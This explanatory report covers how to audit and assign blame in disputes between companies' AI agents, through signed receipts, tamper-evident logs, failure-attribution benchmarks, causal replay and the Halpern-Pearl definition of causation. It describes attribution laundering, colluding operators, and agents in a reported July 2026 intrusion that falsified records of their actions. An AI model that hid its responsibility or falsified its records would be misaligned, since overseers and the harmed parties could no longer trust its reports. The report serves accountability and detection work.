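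The same flaw could have affected the dispute. Suppose the bank's agent required each payment request to refer to a signed record of the order's status. A record showing the order as "active" and one showing it as "canceled" would both be genuine records from different times. The corrected reference would prove which record the supplier relied on, but Alshammari and Bahsi note that it doesn't prove the record was the latest. The bank would still have to ask the retailer.

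Checking an insurance claim took about 0.93 seconds, mostly because the software went through a history of 1,200 checkpoints twice. This delay hardly matters to an investigator, but it is longer than the 0.8 seconds the bank in the dispute took to pay after receiving the request. Without the history check, the median time was 0.35 seconds. The prototype's witness ran in the same program as the log, so the tests don't show how well independent witnesses would work.

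### Internet-Drafts on agent receipts

Companies will find it hard to compare records if every product uses its own format. Several people have submitted proposals to the IETF as Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit and that don't have the IETF's endorsement.

Tom Farley's draft defines a signed receipt for a decision to allow or refuse an action. In the sample software, a proxy between the agent and the tool server issues the receipts, so they are only as independent as the company that runs the proxy. According to Figuera's description in May 2026, the draft didn't cover encryption for a particular recipient or publication in a transparency log.

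Joseph Michalak's draft, AgentROA, includes a plan to publish receipts in logs compatible with SCITT, but the operator controls the gateway that signs the receipts. A third draft, which *Agent Flight Recorder* discusses, defines a common format for agents' audit logs, with a hash chain and optional signatures, but reports no tests. SCITT's own working group had no draft for agents' tool calls in May.

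A common format would make it much easier to combine three companies' logs, but it would not ensure that the entries are true. As Figuera and *Agent Flight Recorder* describe them, none of these drafts requires a signature from the company that receives an agent's message.

### The proposals applied to the dispute

The table shows which of five problems each proposal would expose if the retailer, the supplier and the bank all adopted it. In each case, the supplier controls its own systems, and the retailer keeps an honest record of its own messages.

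| Proposal | Supplier reorders its log later | Supplier never records the cancellation | Supplier shows two versions of entry 2 | Supplier's clock is 4.0 seconds slow | Supplier and bank collude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Flight Recorder | Yes, once published | No | Yes, once published | If companies compare logs | No |
| NovaFabric | Yes, once sealed and logged | No | Yes, with honest witnesses | If companies compare logs | No |
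| ATI | Only if an outsider has a copy | No | Only if others compare copies | If companies compare logs | No |
| HANSARD | Yes, once published | As a mismatch with the retailer's record | Yes, if others check the published fingerprints | If companies compare logs | Only if another company has a record |
| Sello | Yes, for receipts already logged | As a missing receipt | No, receipts have no place in the supplier's log | Yes, from the receipt | No |
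| Evidence bundles | Yes, once witnessed | As a missing receipt, if the policy requires one | Yes, with honest witnesses | Yes, from the receipt | No |

The retailer can't use a missing receipt to prove what the supplier saw, but can treat it as a warning. If the supplier's agent normally returned receipts within half a second, the retailer's agent would know that something was wrong more than a second before the supplier requested payment, and could use that time to contact the bank.

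Receipts would expose the slow clock because they contain the supplier's own time. The retailer could compare the receipt for its cancellation with its own log and see the 3.8-second discrepancy without waiting for an investigator to obtain the supplier's log. Outside timestamps can expose a fast clock, but a slow clock looks the same as a delay in sending the record.

Almost all of these proposals fail if operators collude. For example, the supplier and the bank could agree to record that the payment request arrived before the retailer canceled. The retailer saw none of the messages between them, so its records wouldn't contradict theirs. HANSARD could help if the supplier's model vendor also took part, since the vendor's record of the model call behind the payment request might show a later time.

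### Keeping records private

*Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts each event with a separate key, so an operator can show an auditor three events out of a thousand and keep the rest private. A court that obtained the key for a whole batch could read every event in it. HANSARD publishes only fingerprints and discloses contents under legal process. A company could keep the fingerprints for years at little cost, even if it had to delete the contents sooner.

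Sello's log hides the contents of a receipt but not which service signed it. Anyone who has an agent's token can find all the receipts issued for that token, and could learn how often the agent used each service. ATI's log stores fingerprints of the inputs to each tool, but its names and times can still reveal who does business with whom. The evidence bundles contain the messages themselves, and Alshammari and Bahsi leave a less revealing version for future work.

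The cryptographic warnings of December 2026 affect all of these prototypes. Sello, ATI and the evidence bundles sign with Ed25519. NovaFabric uses Ed25519 and P-256, but its format allows a switch to a post-quantum scheme. Replacing the signatures wouldn't be enough for Sello, because it also encrypts receipts with a method based on a 256-bit elliptic curve. Copies of its public log can't be recalled, so if that method is broken, anyone who has a copy could read the old receipts.

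### Who would have to take part

An operator can adopt *Agent Flight Recorder* or NovaFabric alone, so they are the easiest to start with, but their records are also the weakest evidence against the company that produced them. ATI needs partners to exchange keys and run gateways. Sello is useful only if the services that matter to the owner issue receipts. Evidence bundles need at least a sender and a log, and proof of receipt also needs a cooperative receiver.

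Figuera admits that services have no reason to issue receipts and that none did in 2026, and suggests three ways to change this. Regulators could require receipts, for example as a way to meet the EU AI Act's logging rules. Payment systems could refuse to settle a transaction without one. Or customers could pay more to deal with services that issue them.

The EU rules wouldn't cover ordinary purchases like the one in the dispute, and customers may not value receipts until they have needed one. Payment systems look more promising, but a supplier that will sign a receipt for an order to get paid has an incentive not to sign one for a cancellation. The payment rule would have to cover both orders and cancellations, perhaps by having the bank's agent ask the retailer's agent before each payment whether any message about the order still lacks a receipt.

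The retailer could also write the requirement into its contracts. If a cancellation took effect whenever the supplier failed to return a receipt within a few seconds, the supplier would gain nothing by staying silent. A large retailer could probably insist on such a term, but a small one that depends on a dominant supplier probably couldn't.

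## From the order of events to their causes

In the dispute between the retailer, the supplier and the bank, the retailer's cancellation happened before the bank's payment. This means only that the cancellation could have influenced the payment. The supplier's agent may have ignored the cancellation and requested payment as it would have anyway, or it may have rushed to request it because it had just lost the order. The three logs could contain the same messages in the same order in both cases.

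To find a cause, an investigator has to work out what would have happened without a particular event. There are usually far too many events to test them all, so the investigator first has to narrow them down.

### Provenance graphs and dependency explosion

In 2003, Samuel King and Peter Chen described BackTracker, a tool that starts from a sign of a break-in and works backward through a computer's records to find out how the intruder got in. Such tools build a provenance graph, whose nodes are programs, files and network connections, and whose arrows show information passing from one to another. *VCAUSE* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that adds a new node whenever an item changes, so if a program read a file before an intruder altered the file, the graph doesn't link the program to the alteration.

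The graphs soon become too dense to be useful. *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (Lee, Zhang and Xu, 2013) describes a user who viewed 14 emails and visited 11 websites in 29 minutes. A link in one email led the browser to download a malicious program. The graph showed 225 network connections to the browser, and any of them could have been the source. The connection closest in time to the download was to Google, which was not involved. This problem, called dependency explosion, arises because everything a long-running program has received is a possible cause of everything it does next.

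Lee and colleagues reduced the problem by dividing a program's activity into units, one for each email, click or request it handles, and recording when one unit passes data to another. In the example, this cut the graph from 354 links to 23 and identified the right email.

AI agents make the problem worse because a language model processes its whole context, meaning all the text it has been given so far, to produce each action. If the supplier's agent had 300 earlier messages in its context, all 300 are possible causes of the payment request. Starting each order with an empty context would separate the orders much as Lee and colleagues' units do, but a shared memory would connect them again.

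HANSARD, the design by Sardianos and colleagues, would divide an agent's context by source, so that each message or tool result is one piece. Software would then compare the wording and meaning of each piece with the agent's later actions and discard unlikely links. This filtering only helps investigators decide what to test. Under HANSARD, a link counts as evidence only after investigators have removed the piece, run the agent again and compared the results.

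### Asking software to find the cause

An approach that takes fewer resources is to have software read the log and name the step that caused the failure. The 2025 Who&When benchmark tests this on failed runs by groups of agents. The right answer is the decisive error, which is the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) notes that the best method initially found the exact step only about 14 percent of the time.

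Methods from 2026 do better. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) runs the log through a language model and collects the model's internal activity at each step. It trains a smaller network on 2,540 other runs to recognize the activity that accompanies a decisive error. *FALAT* (2026) searches backward through the dependencies between steps, and an earlier method, CHIEF, builds a causal graph from the log. The table shows how often each method found the exact step, for algorithm-assembled and human-designed groups of agents.

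| Method | Assembled by algorithm | Designed by people |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 16.4% | 5.8% |
| CHIEF, as tested by Jin and colleagues | 39.8% | 24.1% |
| FALAT | 46.0% | 29.1% |
| ReCast | 45.4% | 33.3% |

The methods use different language models, so small differences in their accuracy mean little. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a method that filters the log before passing it to another method, and reports finding the right agent in 72.3 percent of its own tests and the right step in 50.0 percent. These methods can suggest where a developer should look first, but a court would want them to find the right step more than half the time.

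Some benchmarks produce much higher scores. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failures that its developers created by replaying the start of a successful run and planting an error. After training on part of this benchmark, ReCast found 91.4 percent of the errors in its test set. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that planted errors can be easy to spot from superficial clues. For two of the benchmark's agent systems, a simple program that looked at each step's reasoning in isolation found 95 to 100 percent of the errors. In one of these systems, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the planted error, so picking the last step with reasoning was correct 99.7 percent of the time. Models trained on that system's answers lost 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps. They didn't test ReCast, so it's unclear how much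 of its score depends on such clues.

*AgentTrace* (Wang, March 2026) has a similar weakness. It builds a graph with three kinds of link: between consecutive actions by one agent, between sending and receiving a message, and between producing data and using it. The first two are Lamport's rules. AgentTrace then works backward from the visible error and ranks the earlier steps, mostly by their position in the run. It ranked the right step first in 94.9 percent of 550 artificial failures, compared with 68.5 percent for GPT-4 reading the whole log. However, Wang had planted 60 percent of the errors at the second or third step, and ranking by position alone scored 87.3 percent. Wang argues that early planning mistakes also do disproportionate damage in real systems. This is plausible, but it doesn't help an investigator when the mistake came later in the run.

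Wang's test also assumes that the logs are accurate and that each failure has a single cause. Among the 28 failures that AgentTrace got wrong, 12 had several plausible causes. The BLAME benchmark in *POIROT* (2026) includes failures with several faults and counts an answer as correct only if it names exactly the right set.

### Missing and false records

In a dispute, an investigator may have another company's messages but not the instructions and data behind them. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how such gaps affect diagnosis, using 220 failures from three agent systems. With the full record, the paper's standard method identified the step responsible for the failure 30 percent of the time. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, it did so only 17 percent of the time. Accuracy at identifying the responsible agent fell less, from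 66 to 54 percent. Rerunning the system to test suspected causes raised step accuracy to only 33 percent.

Who&When, Who&When Pro, AgentTrace and Chen and colleagues' benchmark do not test records that are split between companies or deliberately falsified. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how these methods would perform in the dispute, where the supplier may have removed the cancellation from its log. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) proposes embedding information about each agent's contribution in the text itself, which could help when the logs are gone.

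Song and colleagues do consider falsified records, but on ordinary computers. Their system lets an administrator check that a cloud service hasn't altered a provenance graph or left out part of an analysis. Producing the proof for this check took 49 milliseconds for an analysis with 100,000 nodes. The system relies on other methods to protect the logs on the computers that create them.

People can also disagree about the cause even when the record is complete. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has several experts label each failure because they may reasonably blame different steps. Chen and colleagues use a rule that contains a judgment about responsibility. If one agent makes a mistake and another was supposed to catch it but didn't, they attribute the failure to the second agent. Under that rule, the answer in the dispute could depend on whether the bank's agent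 had a duty to check the order's status.

### The but-for test

Courts commonly ask whether the harm would have happened but for a particular act. The test works well when the harm depends on one act, but it fails when another act would have been enough to cause it.

Suppose the supplier has a backup agent that will request payment at 10:00:10 if the main agent hasn't done so. The main agent's request leads to the payment, but without it the backup would have obtained the money a few seconds later, so by the but-for test the main agent's request didn't cause the payment. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses a standard example with the same structure. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. Billy's would have broken the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown, but most people would still say that Suzy broke it.

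The but-for test also fails when two acts are each sufficient and both take effect. If a bank releases a payment when either of two agents approves it, and both do, neither approval is a but-for cause. Sardianos and colleagues warn that agents could exploit this through what they call attribution laundering, which spreads a harmful act over several interchangeable agents so that removing any one of them would not change the outcome.

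Halpern's definition builds on earlier work with Judea Pearl. One or more events are the cause of a harm if they meet three conditions:

1. The events and the harm really happened.
2. If the events had been different, and certain other facts had stayed as they actually were, the harm wouldn't have happened.
3. No smaller group of those events meets the second condition.

In the case with the backup agent, the investigator holds fixed the fact that the backup never requested payment. Without the main agent's request, there would then have been no payment, so that request is a cause. This method doesn't identify either of the two approvals alone as a cause, because the other approval also happened and was enough by itself. There would have been no payment only if both approvals were missing, so together they are the cause, and each is part of it.

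Whether an act counts as a cause can depend on how much detail the investigator includes. Halpern shows that if the description distinguishes harm that both acts produced from harm that only one produced, each act becomes a cause in its own right. The two sides in a lawsuit could therefore argue over the description even if they agreed on the definition of causation. Halpern also admits that he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one.

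### Running the incident again

Halpern's definition assumes that the investigator already knows how each event affects the others. HANSARD would try to find out by replay:

1. Before any incident, the companies record each model's version, settings and random seed (the number that determines its random choices), along with every answer from a tool.
2. After an incident, investigators run the agents again, using the recorded answers in place of real tools so that no new payments go out.
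3. They remove one event or agent and repeat the run many times. The other agents can react differently.
4. They compare how often the harm occurs with and without the event or agent.
5. If there is little difference, they try again while holding some of the other events as they were recorded, as Halpern's definition allows.

If the harm occurs in 96 of 100 ordinary replays and in 4 of 100 replays without a particular agent, that agent's estimated effect is 0.92. Investigators would call the agent a cause only if the lower bound of the 95 percent confidence interval were above a threshold they had declared. There may be too many combinations to try them all, so investigators would also have to report how far they searched. Sardianos and colleagues stress that finding no cause within that limit doesn't exonerate anyone.

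Replays can mislead even when the software works. Shah's tool keeps a run unchanged up to a chosen step, then has the agent decide that step again and reruns everything after it. An irrelevant early step can therefore seem important because a later decision happened to come out differently. To avoid this, Shah picks the last step at which deciding again still makes a measurable difference. When a failure needs two bad decisions, studying one at a time can also count the blame twice or miss it altogether, depending on whether the other decision stays fixed. Shah divides the effect between them using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages each decision's contribution over every order in which the decisions could be added. It gave the right answer on small artificial models, but Shah hasn't validated it on real incidents.

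### When the replay isn't faithful

Running many replays accounts for the variation in a language model's answers, but the method works only if each replay starts from the same situation as the original run.

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) tested that assumption without a language model. They saved a simulated environment, in which tools failed at random, at 24 points, then restored it and continued with a fixed set of actions. The saved copies were identical byte for byte, and the restored runs always agreed with one another. But the restored runs differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and at 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20 percent of the time. The saved copies left out the current position in the random number sequence, and restoring that position removed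 all the differences.

An investigator who compared the replays only with one another would have wrongly concluded that they were faithful. In a real incident, the investigator should compare them with the recorded run. Checking only the outcome would also have missed the problem, because the final score never changed in Pakhomov and Nijkamp's test. They found several existing methods that run such experiments on agents, but no reported measurement of how faithful any of those methods' replays are.

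The other obstacle is that the retailer can't run the supplier's agent, and the supplier may be unable to run the same model if the vendor has changed or withdrawn it. Sardianos and colleagues say that investigators should not make a causal claim in that case. Investigators could still replay the retailer's agent with the supplier's recorded messages, but this wouldn't show how the supplier's agent would have reacted to different messages.

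### Harm from a combination of agents

To detect attribution laundering, Sardianos and colleagues propose a number called the synergy residual. The effect of removing an agent, or a group of agents, is the resulting drop in the probability of harm. Then

synergy residual = (joint effect − sum of individual effects) / joint effect,

where the joint effect comes from removing all the agents at once.

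If two agents are interchangeable and either would have done the harm, removing both prevents it, so the joint effect is 1. Removing only one changes nothing, so each individual effect is 0. The residual is (1 − 0) / 1 = 1, the highest possible value. It indicates that the harm came from the combination, although no single agent was decisive.

In the dispute, removing any one of the three agents prevents the payment. Without the retailer's agent there is no order, without the supplier's there is no payment request, and without the bank's nobody pays. The joint effect and each individual effect equal 1, which gives (1 − 3) / 1 = −2. A negative value is typical of a chain in which every agent was necessary.

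The number has not been tested on real incidents. A high value also doesn't show that anyone intended to hide, because companies often keep interchangeable agents so that one can take over if another fails.

### Cause and fault

The retailer's agent is a but-for cause of the payment, even though it canceled the order. HANSARD also uses the Shapley value to divide responsibility among agents. In the dispute, each agent alone could have prevented the payment, so each gets a third of the responsibility. Few people would think the retailer deserves as much blame as a supplier that requested payment 1.8 seconds after receiving the cancellation.

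Whether an event counts as a cause also depends on how the harm is defined. If the harm is that the bank paid $480,000, the cancellation was probably not a cause, unless it prompted the supplier's request. If the harm is that the bank paid for a canceled order, the cancellation was a but-for cause by definition, because without it there would have been no canceled order to pay for.

Sardianos and colleagues argue that accountability depends instead on who could have foreseen the harm and who could have stopped it. They also cite a study in which no formal measure of responsibility consistently matched people's judgments. The causal analysis can show that the supplier's request mattered, but someone still has to decide whether the supplier should have checked for a cancellation first.

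### The agent's own explanation

HANSARD doesn't use the agent's later explanations or the reasoning it wrote at the time to establish why it requested payment, because research from 2023 found that what language models say about their answers doesn't always reflect what influenced them.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment in which researchers gave models the same wrong claim, word for word, either as the model's own earlier thought or as something from a user, a tool or memory. The models were 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to point out the error when the claim was presented as coming from outside. An agent explaining why it accepted a claim might overlook this influence and not mention where the claim came from.

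Ignoring the agents' reasoning would still throw away useful information. When Xu and Gao removed it from one set of logs, three leading models' accuracy at finding the planted error fell by 42 to 46 percentage points. GPT-4.1's fell from 58.8 percent to about 15 percent. But those agents had no apparent reason to mislead anyone. After the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, investigators also used the agents' reasoning to correct an earlier theory about the agents' goal, but some of the same agents had falsified records of their actions.

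An agent's explanation can therefore suggest what to test. If the supplier's agent wrote that the cancellation looked like a question about delivery, investigators could replace it with an unmistakable cancellation, leave everything else unchanged, and run the agent many times. If the agent still requested payment just as often, the misreading probably wasn't the cause. If it usually stopped requesting payment, investigators would have evidence for the explanation beyond the agent's own account. The supplier would have to allow the test, because it controls the agent.
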